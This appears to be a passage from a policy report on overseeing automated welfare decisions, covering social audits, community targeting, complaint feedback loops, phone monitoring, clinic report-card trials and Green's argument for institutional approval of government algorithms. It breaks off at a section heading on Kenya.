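In participatory review, people affected by automated decisions, or people who live alongside them, check the system's outputs as a group. An interpreter can help the widow tell a tribunal that she has no salary, but her neighbours knew that before the office refused her. What the group can correct depends on the power the office gives it.

| Power | What residents can do about a wrong refusal |
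|---|---|
| To be informed | Read the list of decisions on the wall of the village office |
| To advise | Tell an official that the refusal is wrong, which he may ignore |
| To judge cases | Decide that the household gets the benefit |
| To block | Stop the list, or the whole system, until the office corrects it |

Residents have causal power, the first condition for meaningful oversight, only if they can judge or block decisions. Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, describe a study of 101 South African public works programmes in which communities advised on decisions, shared in them or made them alone. The degree of participation was strongly related to how much work and training the programmes provided. But communities that took charge may have been better organised to begin with.

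Participatory review is still needed when a community was consulted before the system was built. A village might approve a proxy means test in principle and discover a year later that it classifies every family with a tin roof as well off. At a village meeting, residents can raise the case of someone who never filed an appeal. They can also notice patterns that no single appeal would reveal, for example that eleven widows lost their rations in the same month.

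### Social audits in India

A social audit is a public check of official records against the testimony of the people they concern. India's rural employment guarantee, which a 2005 law created, promised every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year and made village meetings responsible for auditing the projects. Few villages did so unaided. The state of Andhra Pradesh therefore organised the audits itself, in five steps:

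1. Auditors notify the subdistrict office and use the right-to-information law to demand payrolls and project documents.
2. They recruit local people who work on the programme and train them for two days.
3. For about a week, teams visit the workers named on the payrolls, ask whether they did the work and received the money, and inspect the worksites.
4. At a public hearing, the auditors read out complaints, witnesses confirm them, and the officials responsible, who must attend, can defend themselves.
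5. The presiding officer records who was at fault. From 2010, a vigilance office had to report what happened to those officials.

The social audits cost between 0.5 and 1 per cent of programme spending. Centre for Policy Research's *Strengthening Public Accountability* counts 1,736 audits by March 2011, with 200 to 800 people at each hearing. BehanBox reports that the hearings give many women, Dalits (members of castes once treated as untouchable) and Adivasis (indigenous people) a rare chance to confront officials in public. In 2017 the state of Meghalaya passed a law that extends social audits to other public schemes. Under the law, facilitators take their findings to a village meeting.

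The audits found plenty of wrongdoing but did little to prevent it. Afridi and Iversen studied official reports on up to three rounds of audits in 300 village councils in Andhra Pradesh between 2006 and 2010. Repeated audits did not reduce the number of irregularities. The amount involved in each wage-related irregularity fell modestly, but irregularities over building materials, which are harder for villagers to detect, became more common. They attribute this largely to weak follow-up, since nobody had a firm deadline for punishing offenders. They contrast the audits with community monitoring of clinics in Uganda, which ended with a written plan of who would do what and by when.

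A larger test in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, shows how hard the results can be to interpret. In 2019 the state's audit agency and a team of researchers randomly assigned 2,178 of 3,437 village councils to an audit. The agency audited only 40 per cent of them, and it also audited 2 per cent of the comparison group, so the difference between the groups understates the effect of an actual audit by a factor of about 2.6. Even so, officials recorded fewer days of work in the councils assigned to an audit, and the drop lasted for months.

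*Do At-Scale Social Audits Improve Service Delivery* (2021), the researchers' plan for a follow-up survey, gives two possible reasons for the lower wage spending. Officials may have stopped listing people who never worked, or they may have stopped offering work to people who needed it. Either change would save the state the same wages. The survey was to ask the workers on the payroll whether they had really done the work.

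To find exclusion errors in an automated programme, auditors would have to start from the list of refusals instead of a payroll, and see the record behind each refusal. In Telangana, a team could have visited the families whom the software had tagged as car owners and checked whether they had a car.

### Villagers and auditors on Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared community checks with professional audits in 608 Javanese villages, each about to build a road with public money. He told some villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was 4 per cent. In others, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where project leaders accounted for their spending, and in some of these it added anonymous comment forms. Engineers later dug into the finished roads, measured the sand, rock and gravel, and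 compared the actual cost with the claimed cost.

The certainty of an audit cut missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent. The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or roughly 40 per cent. Neither the invitations nor the comment forms reduced missing spending by more than about three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

These villages could already block funding, because project leaders received the money in three instalments and needed the meeting's approval for the second and third. But usually only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults attended, and most of them were local leaders. Many villagers considered it rude to come uninvited. The meetings agreed on a serious response, such as returning money or requesting an outside audit, only 3 per cent of the time.

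Participation worked better where people could recover something of their own. The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did not reduce missing materials. Olken doubts that villagers simply knew more about wages, because their suspicions tracked inflated material prices better than stolen pay. More probably, workers came to the meetings to claim what the project owed them. Refused applicants might likewise contest their own refusals but leave it to others to challenge a faulty matching rule.

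*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that participation did substantially reduce missing spending in villages without a government audit. It also found that the effect disappeared where an audit was due, and that people in those villages attended less, spoke less and were less likely to raise problems, perhaps because they expected the auditors to handle them. An agency that wants both kinds of oversight should probably give them different jobs. For example, auditors could test the matching rule while residents check the facts about each household.

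### Ranking neighbours with cards and string

In community targeting, residents choose who receives a benefit. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested it in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods, averaging 54 households each, where the government was making a one-time payment of about $3. Researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to a proxy means test with 49 indicators, a community ranking, or a hybrid in which officials applied the test to the households that the community had ranked poorest.

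At a ranking meeting, a facilitator first asked residents to correct the list of households and discuss what distinguishes poor families from richer ones. He then hung a string across the room, where one end stood for the poorest households and the other for the best-off, and drew two name cards at random. The residents said which household was better off, and he pinned the cards in that order. He placed the remaining cards in the same way, then read out the full ranking so that people could object. The payments went to the lowest-ranked households, up to a quota that nobody at the meeting knew.

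The researchers had already surveyed household consumption, so they could count each method's errors. Against a poverty line of about $2 a day, the proxy means test misclassified 30 per cent of households, and the community and hybrid methods misclassified about 33 per cent. The difference was only marginally significant and came mostly from families near the line. All the methods missed about half of the poor.

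Residents nevertheless liked the community method much better. Neighbourhoods that used it put about 60 per cent fewer complaints in the comment box than those with the proxy means test. Fewer complaints matter in practice, because protests over the lists for Indonesia's national cash programme had led more than 2,000 village officials to refuse to take part. But the result also confirms that complaints are a poor measure of accuracy, since the community method produced slightly more errors, at least by the government's definition. People were just as satisfied when only a few local leaders had attended the meeting, so knowing that somebody local had decided may have been enough.

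The most useful result for oversight is that villagers' rankings helped to predict a household's consumption even after Alatas and colleagues had accounted for everything in the proxy means test. The villagers knew things that the formula did not capture, which is the advantage a reviewer needs over software. The researchers did not ask them to correct a list that the formula had produced, but an office could use their knowledge that way.

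In the hypothetical district, 80 of the 800 refusals are wrong. If village meetings nominate 60 refused households for a second look and half of them are eligible, an official who spends an hour visiting each one would correct 30 errors in 60 hours. Reading all 800 files at twenty minutes each would take about 267 hours, and the files might not contain evidence of the errors.

### Community knowledge against machine learning

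*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared community meetings with newer ways of identifying the poorest 21 per cent of households for a cash programme in southern Bangladesh. One newer method was a machine-learning model that predicted consumption from 1,578 measures of mobile phone use, such as how often people topped up their credit. The researchers checked every method against a consumption survey of 5,006 households.

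The table converts their results to a population of 1,000 households, of which each method selects 210. A rank correlation of 1 means that the method put households in the same order as their actual consumption, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

| Method | Poorest 210 households correctly selected | Rank correlation with consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 109 | 0.65 |
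| Phone data | 67 | 0.23 |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 65 | 0.32 |
| Community meeting | 55 | 0.15 |
| Random choice | 44 | 0.00 |

The meetings did only slightly better than a lottery. The comparison favours the proxy means test, because Aiken and colleagues fitted it to consumption data from the same area and then judged it by consumption. They had asked people at the meetings to identify the households with the lowest socio-economic status instead. The task was also harder than in the Indonesian meetings, because only 12 to 25 people attended each meeting and the area's neighbourhoods averaged about 120 households.

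The private ratings are a more encouraging sign for participatory review. Surveyors asked residents individually about eight randomly chosen households, and the residents' average answers were about as accurate as the phone data. Some knowledge may be lost when people have to speak in front of their neighbours. However, no money depended on the ratings, and people might answer less honestly if it did.

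### Which definition of poverty an error is measured against

Community meetings in Bangladesh were more likely than the proxy means test to choose widows and widowers, even among households with the same consumption. An economist would count some of these choices as errors, but the villagers might say that a widow is poorer than a married couple who eat equally well, because she has less to fall back on. In Indonesia, which of the two methods does better depends on the standard used to judge them.

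| Standard of comparison | Proxy means test | Community ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' view of their own wealth | 0.34 | 0.45 |

These are also rank correlations, so a higher figure means closer agreement. The community method comes closer to both local standards. In Bangladesh, however, the proxy means test predicted people's own sense of their poverty better than the meetings did.

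A health insurance programme in Kenya left the definition of poverty open. In 2020 the government began to pay for insurance for a million poor households, which it planned to identify with a national proxy means test. County governments insisted on choosing the households themselves, and relied on village elders, chiefs and community health volunteers. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (Maritim et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 23 people involved and a workshop with 57. One county official said that "poverty at the local level is social, it is not mathematical". Another participant pointed out that the same person could qualify in one county and not in the next.

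The interviews cannot show how many errors either approach made, but they do show that the Kenyan lists reflected more than local knowledge and that the local judges had less power than they seemed to have. In one round, counties learned on 21 December that they had 24 hours to submit names. Some staff signed people up in markets instead of visiting homes. The insurer then registered only 882,291 of the 1,509,037 submitted households, having removed many because of duplicates, existing cover or mismatches with civil records. Counties received little feedback on who had been dropped or why, so a volunteer could not correct a misspelled name.

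The standard should depend on what residents are disputing. If the law promises help to households below a certain level of consumption, a neighbour who reports that a man lost his job is giving evidence about whether the man's household qualifies, and a reviewer should correct the case. If the neighbours say that widows deserve help at a higher level of consumption, they disagree with the legal test itself. They may be right, but then the legislature or ministry should change the rule for all widows, because otherwise help will depend on which village a widow lives in. The proxy means test should never be the standard, because it only estimates consumption and may be the source of the error.

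### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel reviews how a system works rather than ranking individual neighbours. The agency usually chooses members by lottery and reserves places for groups that might otherwise be missing. Over several days, officials and critics explain the system and members question them, and the panel then votes on recommendations. The panel can only advise unless the agency commits beforehand to do more.

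There is much less evidence on such panels than on ranking meetings. In 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 36 members in all, considered whether AI should have to explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. They generally preferred accuracy in medicine but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. Evidently, people without technical training can draw sensible distinctions after a few days. But the jurors discussed hypothetical systems, and the organisers recruited them as members of the public, not as people affected by the systems.

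Amsterdam came closer to participatory review when it presented Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, to a council that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the model, but the city piloted it in 2023, then abandoned it because it was still biased and did no better than caseworkers. If the council had been able to block the model, applicants would not have been subjected to the pilot, but the city would have had less evidence about whether the model worked.

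### Do those affected know best?

Advocates of participation usually argue that residents know their own circumstances and have the strongest reason to get the decision right. Local leaders did not capture the process in Indonesia, though critics usually warn that they will. Meetings limited to a few leaders made no more errors than open ones, and leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money in community-ranked neighbourhoods than under the proxy means test.

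But only $3 was at stake there. A place on Kenya's lists was worth a year's health insurance, and KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) reports that chiefs, ward representatives and members of parliament influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters. When schoolchildren took Olken's comment forms home, missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, although not every version of the estimate was statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads handed out the forms, the comments were more favourable and spending did not improve. These results suggest that an agency should choose participants by lottery or invite them through a channel that local leaders do not control. It could also visit a random sample of the households the participants select. Checking every selected household, as the Indonesian hybrid did, cost more and made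 the list no more accurate.

A majority may also exclude minorities without any leader's help. Aiken and colleagues found no evidence that the Bangladeshi meetings did this, but their estimate is imprecise. Households with a minority head could have been anywhere from about 15 percentage points less likely to 13 points more likely to be chosen than similar households. Since the programme selected only 21 per cent of households, the estimate does not rule out severe discrimination. Raising attendance alone may not change much. Daytime meetings in Indonesia raised the share of households represented by women by about 10 percentage points, with no measurable effect on the list.

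A safer design would let the community add households for review but not remove any, so that neighbours could not use the meeting to punish a family. The agency would need to set aside part of the budget for these additions, because otherwise each one would take another household's place. It should also publish how often the meetings nominate people from each group, and still let individuals appeal to somebody outside the village.

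Agencies often leave residents' time out of the cost of participation. A ranking meeting in Indonesia lasted about 1.7 hours, and 45 per cent of households attended. At that rate, ranking a district of 100,000 households would take about 76,000 hours of residents' time, equivalent to 40 people working full time for a year. Fifteen officials could read every refusal in such a district in a year. The Indonesian method appeared cheaper than the proxy means test, at $65 a neighbourhood against $146, partly because the $65 excludes residents' time, worth $45.

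Accuracy also seems to fall as the meeting goes on. Households whose cards came up first were about 6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than those whose cards came up last, although this difference is not quite statistically significant. An agency could pay people to attend and ask them only about refusals and borderline cases. If a neighbourhood of 54 households had ten such cases, the meeting might last twenty minutes.

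Privacy is harder to reconcile with public review. A participant in Kenya objected that "the world need not know that I am a poor person", and others told Maritim and colleagues that being labelled poor discouraged people from using the insurance. The Indonesian organisers posted lists of recipients at food stalls and mosques. Social audits depend on this openness, since neighbours can expose a false entry only if they can see it. The case for publishing information is strongest when it shows what officials did with public money and weakest when it reveals details such as a household's illness or debts. An agency could publish names and payments but collect information about living conditions privately, as the surveyors did in Bangladesh. Anyone who wants their neighbours to hear their whole case could still ask for a public hearing.

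Finally, residents usually cannot inspect the software. They can still say that a man owns no car, but it is hard for them to judge whether a matching threshold is too loose. A panel could choose an independent technician, paid by the agency, and have the power to make the agency re-run past cases with a different threshold. If the software refused 300 households at the old setting and 240 at the new one, members could ask for home visits to the 60 whose results changed, and judge the threshold by the families it excludes without reading any code.

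## Turning complaints into corrections

If eleven widows in one village lose their rations in the same month, their neighbours may suspect a common cause, but only someone with access to the software and its records can find it. A feedback loop is a process by which complaints and observed errors lead to changes in the system and to new decisions in past cases. It has seven steps:

1. Receive the complaint through a channel the person can use.
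2. Record it together with the decision it concerns, including the rule and the database entry behind the refusal.
3. Group it with other complaints that have the same cause.
4. Trace the cause to a piece of data, a rule or a model.
5. Correct the fault.
6. Decide every affected past case again, including the cases of people who never complained.
7. Tell all of these people what went wrong and what they will now receive.

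An office that stops after the second step and settles the complaint by itself has helped one person and left the fault in place.

### One field and four thousand refusals

The software matched the widow to a salaried woman with the same name and birth year. Suppose the salary register holds full birth dates, but the program that copies it into the benefits system reads only the year. In twelve months the software refuses 60,000 people because it finds a salary recorded for them, and in 4,000 of those cases the salary belongs to somebody else. The widow complains. A clerk sees that the two birth dates are five months apart, restores her ration in twenty minutes and closes the case.

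If 5 per cent of the 4,000 wrongly refused households complain, the country's 40 district offices receive 200 complaints, or five each in a year. No clerk sees enough of them to suspect a pattern. The ministry can truthfully report that its offices resolved every complaint, but the other 3,800 households are still refused, and the software wrongly refuses more each month.

The same 200 complaints would stand out if clerks recorded the cause of each one and the ministry counted causes across districts. A programmer could then rerun the year's matches with full birth dates and list everyone whose match disappears. The widow's complaint alone would have been enough if her clerk had asked why the software accepted the wrong date. Finding the same 4,000 errors by reading files would take over 1,300 hours at twenty minutes a file, and clerks would have to know which files to open.

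The correction can create new errors. Where registrars guessed many birth dates, two records of the same person often show different dates, so a rule that requires identical dates would also clear some people who do earn a salary. An official should check perhaps a hundred of the cleared cases by hand before the ministry restores the rest.

Money is a bigger obstacle. If each household has lost six months of a $20 benefit, paying back the 200 who complained costs $24,000, and paying back all 4,000 costs $480,000. A ministry that is short of money therefore has a reason to treat complaints one at a time. A rule could counter this by requiring the ministry to search its past decisions for similar errors once offices have upheld five complaints with the same recorded cause.

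### Why silence may mean exclusion

Complaints are a biased sample of errors because they come only from people who know about the decision, can reach the office and expect an answer. Two districts with equally bad software could therefore receive different numbers of complaints, even excluding those from people it correctly refused.

| | District with a service desk | Remote district |
|---|---|---|
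| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who complain | 30% | 3% |
| Complaints | 300 | 30 |

An official who compares the figures in the last row will think the problem is ten times as large in the first district, and will probably send the extra reviewers there. If that district later closes its desk and the share who complain drops to 6 per cent, complaints will fall from 300 to 60. The minister could then announce an 80 per cent improvement, although the software still makes all 1,000 errors.

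Real complaint counts can be just as misleading. India's subsidised food system serves hundreds of millions of people, and researchers have estimated that 32 per cent of the food fails to reach them. Yet *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that the authorities registered only 8,292 complaints about the system between 2012 and 2016. This national count may omit complaints that people made to state or local offices, but the true total could reflect the scale of the problem only if the count missed nearly all complaints.

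Camps for displaced people in Somalia recorded 9,594 requests and complaints in the first quarter of 2026, half as many as in the previous quarter, according to ReliefWeb's *Somalia* (2026). Need had probably not halved, since the country had declared a national drought in November. ReliefWeb noted in its report on the previous quarter that funding cuts had affected the complaint system.

Whose problems an agency hears about also depends on the channel it uses. The charity Action Against Hunger runs a free phone line in Somalia with female operators who speak several languages. *Who gets heard?* (Amulo, Gelle and colleagues, 2026) reports that women made 671 calls to the line between January and October 2024, while men made 342. In interviews with 105 callers, 86 per cent of those who said they never spoke up at community meetings were women. An agency that relied on meetings would therefore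 hear mostly from men.

To remedy this, officials can contact a random sample of refused people. If they reach 200 in each of the two districts and 10 per cent of refusals are wrong, they will find about 20 errors in each, and their estimates will usually fall between 6 and 14 per cent. That is precise enough to show that the remote district is not ten times better. They should ask about facts, such as whether the person has a job and with whom, and check some answers against documents. They also need to visit some people without phones, who may have different problems. Even then, the sample omits anyone who gave up before applying, as some South Africans probably did when applications for the relief grant moved online.

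### Phoning farmers in Telangana

Telangana, where software matched a rickshaw puller to another man's car, has also tested phoning people instead of waiting for them to complain. In May 2018 the state began distributing about $0.9 billion to 5.7 million farmers, at 4,000 rupees ($55) per acre. Officials handed out paper cheques at a single meeting in each village. Farmers who missed the meeting had to collect their cheques from a subdistrict office, which required signatures from two officials.

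Muralidharan and colleagues randomly selected 122 of the 498 agricultural officers in charge of distribution. The state's commissioner of agriculture told these officers that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers. Callers would ask whether and when each cheque had arrived and whether anyone had demanded a bribe, and the officers' supervisors would see the results. The other officers were not told this. The calls took about four minutes, and nearly half of the farmers in the sample completed one.

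The researchers measured the effect with bank records, which also covered farmers without phones. Where officers expected no calls, 69 per cent of farmers cashed their cheques before the monsoon, when they needed the money for seeds and fertiliser, and 83 per cent cashed them eventually. Monitoring raised the share who cashed them before the monsoon by 2.4 percentage points and the share who ever cashed them by 1.3. The number of farmers who never got their money fell by 7.8 per cent, so 17,771 more were paid.

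These effects are small, but the calls cost only about $36,000, or 3.6 cents for each additional dollar that reached a farmer. The quarter of farmers with the least land gained the most, 2.2 percentage points. Officers did not noticeably favour farmers whose phone numbers were on file, although only those farmers could report on the officers.

The officers' ratings cannot explain the improvement, because they arrived in July, after farmers had cashed 95 per cent of the cheques they would ever cash. Officers evidently worked harder because they expected the calls. The experiment is therefore good evidence that random calls can motivate officials, but it did not test whether an agency learns from the answers and corrects its system.

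It also concerned people the state had already accepted, and farmers missing from the land register got no cheque and no call. An officer who tries harder can find a farmer who missed the village meeting, but he can't change a matching rule that way.

Still, the method would transfer easily to refusals. The call centre cost roughly $3.40 for each farmer it reached, so calling the 400 refused people in the two imaginary districts would cost about $1,400. Farmers' answers matched the bank records in 88.6 per cent of cases. But when Muralidharan and colleagues used each source to rank pairs of officers in the same district, the rankings differed 31 per cent of the time, largely because each officer's sample was small. They consider the phone data good enough to decide which officers need prompting, but perhaps too unreliable for serious personnel decisions without several rounds of calls. A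 benefits agency could likewise use calls to decide which refusal reasons to investigate, and check the documents before reversing an individual decision.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Pressure can also come from the people who use a service. Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, tested this at 50 rural clinics in Uganda, where about half of the staff were absent on a typical day and patients waited more than two hours. In the communities around 25 of the clinics, chosen at random, local organisations gave residents and staff a report card on their clinic's performance, met each group separately, and then brought them together to agree on a plan.

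After a year and only two rounds of meetings, these clinics served 20 per cent more outpatients than the others, and deaths of children under five were 26 per cent lower, according to Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*. The researchers still found large gains more than four years after the programme began, including a 23 per cent reduction in child mortality, although there had been little further support. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018), in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed that staff behaviour and clinic use had changed, but were more cautious about other results.

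Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, without report cards, at 13 of another 25 clinics, and it had little effect. Residents who had seen the report cards made plans about absent staff, opening hours and waiting times, which the clinic could change, while those who had not mostly asked higher authorities for money and supplies. Villagers who know only that many neighbours have lost their rations may likewise petition for more food. If the office tells them that it refused 30 local families for owning a car, they can say which of those families have no car.

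In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) copied the original design as closely as they could and tested it on a much larger scale. They compared results after 20 months at 187 health centres and in 7,288 households.

| | First trial | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Programme began | 2004 | 2014 |
| Health centres | 50 | 187 |
| National deaths under five per 1,000 births | 117 | 59 |
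| Monitoring by residents | Increased | No measurable change |
| Use of clinics | Up 20% after a year | No measurable change |
| Deaths of children under five | Down 26% after a year | No measurable change |

The later programme did improve treatment slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations, and patients were a little more satisfied. Health centres in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. But staff seem to have responded to the programme itself, since residents put no more pressure on them than before.

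Raffler and colleagues think the results differed mainly because Ugandan health care had improved in the meantime. When many sick children never see a nurse, a programme that brings more of them to a clinic can save lives, and by 2014 there was less room for such gains. Child deaths did fall in the part of their sample where mortality had been highest, and a similar programme in Sierra Leone, where child mortality was even higher, also reduced deaths. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the places differ in many other ways. Chance may also have contributed, since small trials that find very large effects often overestimate them.

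Residents' lack of power may explain why the later programme produced no pressure. They could not discipline a nurse, and they could not easily tell whether she was neglecting her work or had no supplies. The effect on treatment quality was nearly twice as large where local government officials, who had authority over staff, came to the meetings. The officials chose whether to attend, so the difference may partly reflect where they went. But it fits the Telangana result, where officers worked harder when their superiors were going to see the figures. Uganda's government also runs public forums where citizens can question officials. *The impact of community-based monitoring on public service delivery* (Mogues, Van Campenhout and colleagues, 2023) evaluates these in another randomised trial, and Raffler and colleagues describe the effects as weak.

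A benefits clerk can blame the software as easily as a nurse can blame the drug supply, and the clerk will often be right. In those cases, public pressure on the clerk does no good unless it reaches whoever controls the software's rules.

### How often people hear back

Aid agencies have more experience with complaint lines than most welfare ministries, and their record is poor. Humanitarian organisations in the Central African Republic have set up around 1,000 complaint channels since 2019, many of them because donors required one for each project. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *From Feedback to Action in the Central African Republic* reports that in a 2023 survey, only 27 per cent of aid recipients knew how to complain, and only 24 per cent of those who had complained got a response. At those rates, even if everyone who knew how to complain had done so, fewer than 7 per cent of recipients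 would have got a response.

The agencies then tried a shared system. Field staff collected complaints in person, sent them through a common platform to the responsible organisation, and carried the reply back. In 2023 the platform handled nearly 7,500 comments and complaints, with a response rate of 78 per cent. The two response rates cover different groups of people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many complaints had gone unanswered because nobody was clearly responsible for them.

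A complaint may get a reply without being resolved. In the Somali camps, aid providers reported resolving 4 per cent of the 5,223 requests and complaints whose referral was complete. In the region around the capital, they mainly explained that they were still assessing the request or lacked the money. Better complaint handling can't make up for a shortage of money for food rations.

Collecting complaints is also easier than acting on them. Community Engagement Hub's *Community Engagement and Accountability Global Progress Report 2026* (2026) covers 66 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. Of these, 62 per cent had a feedback system, and 41 per cent could give a concrete example of feedback that led to action. Fourteen per cent met all five criteria for a fully functioning system, one of which is responding to 70 per cent of the feedback that calls for action. The societies volunteered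 for the survey and assessed themselves, so the true figures are probably lower. CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026) finds that complaint mechanisms and standards have multiplied across the sector without consistently changing how organisations behave, and that community engagement is among the first things organisations cut when money is short.

People who expect no answer stop complaining. ALNAP's *Putting people at the centre* cites a finding that only 33 per cent of aid recipients felt able to give feedback or complain. ALNAP's *Listening is not enough* describes people who feel so powerless that they often do not try. Telling households about corrections therefore gives them a reason to report the next error.

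Action Against Hunger has changed how it works in Somalia in response to complaints to its phone line. In August 2024 several callers complained that trucks were delivering salty water. The supplier compensated the community, and the charity now consults residents and then specifies the water source in its contracts. Other callers asked why they had received no cash after registering for it. Staff began to explain at registration how long the checks would take, and such calls fell by 84 per cent between 2024 and 2025. This account comes from the charity's own staff, and registering fewer people would also have reduced the calls. But in both cases somebody noticed what the complaints had in common and had the authority to fix the problem.

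### Sorting complaints with AI

Software can help staff group complaints, which takes a long time by hand when people describe their problems in their own words. The chatbot that India added to its national complaint portal in May 2026 chooses the ministry and category for each caller. This helps send complaints to the right office, but a category such as "ration card" doesn't identify what went wrong. Two women may both say "they stopped my rations" when one lost them because of a false salary match and the other because of a misspelled village name.

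The cause of a complaint can usually be found in the decision record rather than in the caller's account. If an agency links each complaint to its record, a spreadsheet is enough to count complaints by refusal reason, source database and matching score. The agency can then compare how often reviewers uphold complaints for each reason. If they uphold 70 per cent of complaints about salary matches and 10 per cent of all others, the salary match deserves attention first. A language model is more useful when the records are poor, or when callers mention something that no database contains, such as a clerk who demands a fee.

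Grouping complaints also works despite labelling mistakes that would be serious in an individual case. If a model labels 90 per cent of the 200 birth-date complaints correctly, those 180 are more than enough to reveal the fault. But if the office also uses the label to decide who handles each complaint, 20 people may wait in the wrong queue or be told that their problem belongs to another department. A clerk should therefore be able to change the label, and the office should never close a complaint because of its label alone. Ranking problems by the number of complaints would also bring back the selection problem, because faults that mainly affect remote districts would stay at the bottom of the list.

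### Where the loop breaks

The process probably fails most often between tracing a fault and correcting it. District staff hear the complaints, but a ministry in the capital controls the rule and another agency controls the database. A clerk who reports that the salary register is out of date may be asking three institutions to act, and she has no authority over any of them. The ministry can speed up corrections by naming one official who must, within a fixed number of days, either order a change or explain in writing why not.

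Sometimes only a contractor can change the code. An official who has traced the widow's refusal to the missing birth dates must then request a change, which the contractor may price as new work or schedule for next year. The agency can usually stop the errors while it negotiates, because it still controls its own decisions. It can tell clerks not to refuse anyone on the basis of a salary match until they have compared the full birth dates, although this takes staff time. To find past cases, however, the agency needs a copy of the decision records, and a contract that leaves them with the contractor makes the sixth step nearly impossible.

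Fear can keep people from complaining at all. A woman who reports the ration shop owner may have to buy from him next week, and a village chief who helped to draw up a list may hear about every complaint about it. Raffler and colleagues suggest that some Ugandans may have worried that criticism of a clinic would look like opposition to the government, although the programme worked no better where the ruling party was weak. Only 56 per cent of the Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had clear procedures for handling sensitive complaints safely and promptly.

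A phone line that bypasses local officials reduces this risk, but in a small village the details of a complaint can identify the person who made it. Correcting all affected cases together protects people better. The shop owner can guess that the widow complained if the ministry restores only her ration, but not if it restores 4,000 rations on the same day.

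## Oversight by institutions: approval, audit and disclosure

Institutional oversight controls whether an agency may use a system, how well the system must perform and what the agency must publish about it. A ministry that restores 4,000 rations on one day may still have withheld them for a year. Before the first refusal, somebody could have compared full birth dates on a few hundred records, and a body outside the ministry could have made that test a condition of using the software.

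### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments should move the main burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. He uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment when the software produces an output, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

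He surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, including the data protection laws of Kenya and South Africa. Fourteen require that officials keep the discretion to depart from an output. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defines it precisely. He found the documents by searching for recent laws and reading news and academic coverage, and ten of them concern risk-scoring tools in American courts and child welfare. The survey therefore shows what kinds of policy exist but can't establish how common each kind is.

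Green's first premise is that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. London police who checked matches from live face recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

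The experiments on reviewers' error detection broadly support Green, but his premise, that overseers usually check software that predicts better than they do, is too strong for much of welfare administration. It may be true of a judge guessing who will reoffend, but not of a benefits official who can get evidence that the software lacks. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

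The second premise is that an ineffective safeguard does harm, because it makes faulty systems look safe and shifts blame to junior staff. When Detroit police arrested a black man on a false face match, the police chief blamed the investigators and the department disciplined two of them. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green supports this premise with cases like Detroit's rather than by comparing places that do and don't require human oversight, so it is plausible but less well established than the first.

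He also argues that even a perfect reviewer can correct only outputs that depart from the rule, and that accurate review makes an unjust rule harder to oppose.

### Justification, then approval

Green would therefore require agencies to pass two stages before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses are ruled out however accurate the software is. For the rest, whether the algorithm is appropriate depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests.

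| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is untrustworthy | Mostly people, with software only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mostly software | Mostly people, with software only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it must also show that they can do so effectively. Green suggests testing human oversight first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, then with officials, and monitoring officials' overrides after launch. Without good evidence, the presumption is that human oversight will fail.

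In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and approves or rejects the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology.

Weak states may struggle to do any of this, because an office with too few reviewers is likely to be short of statisticians too. But an evaluation happens once per system, while reviewers have to work on every case. Four people working on an evaluation for six months use about 3,500 hours. In that time they could review about 10,500 files at twenty minutes each, which is fewer than the number of appeals South Africa's grant tribunal receives in a day.

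Kenya offers a test of whether the skills are really what is missing.

### How Kenya sets a health premium

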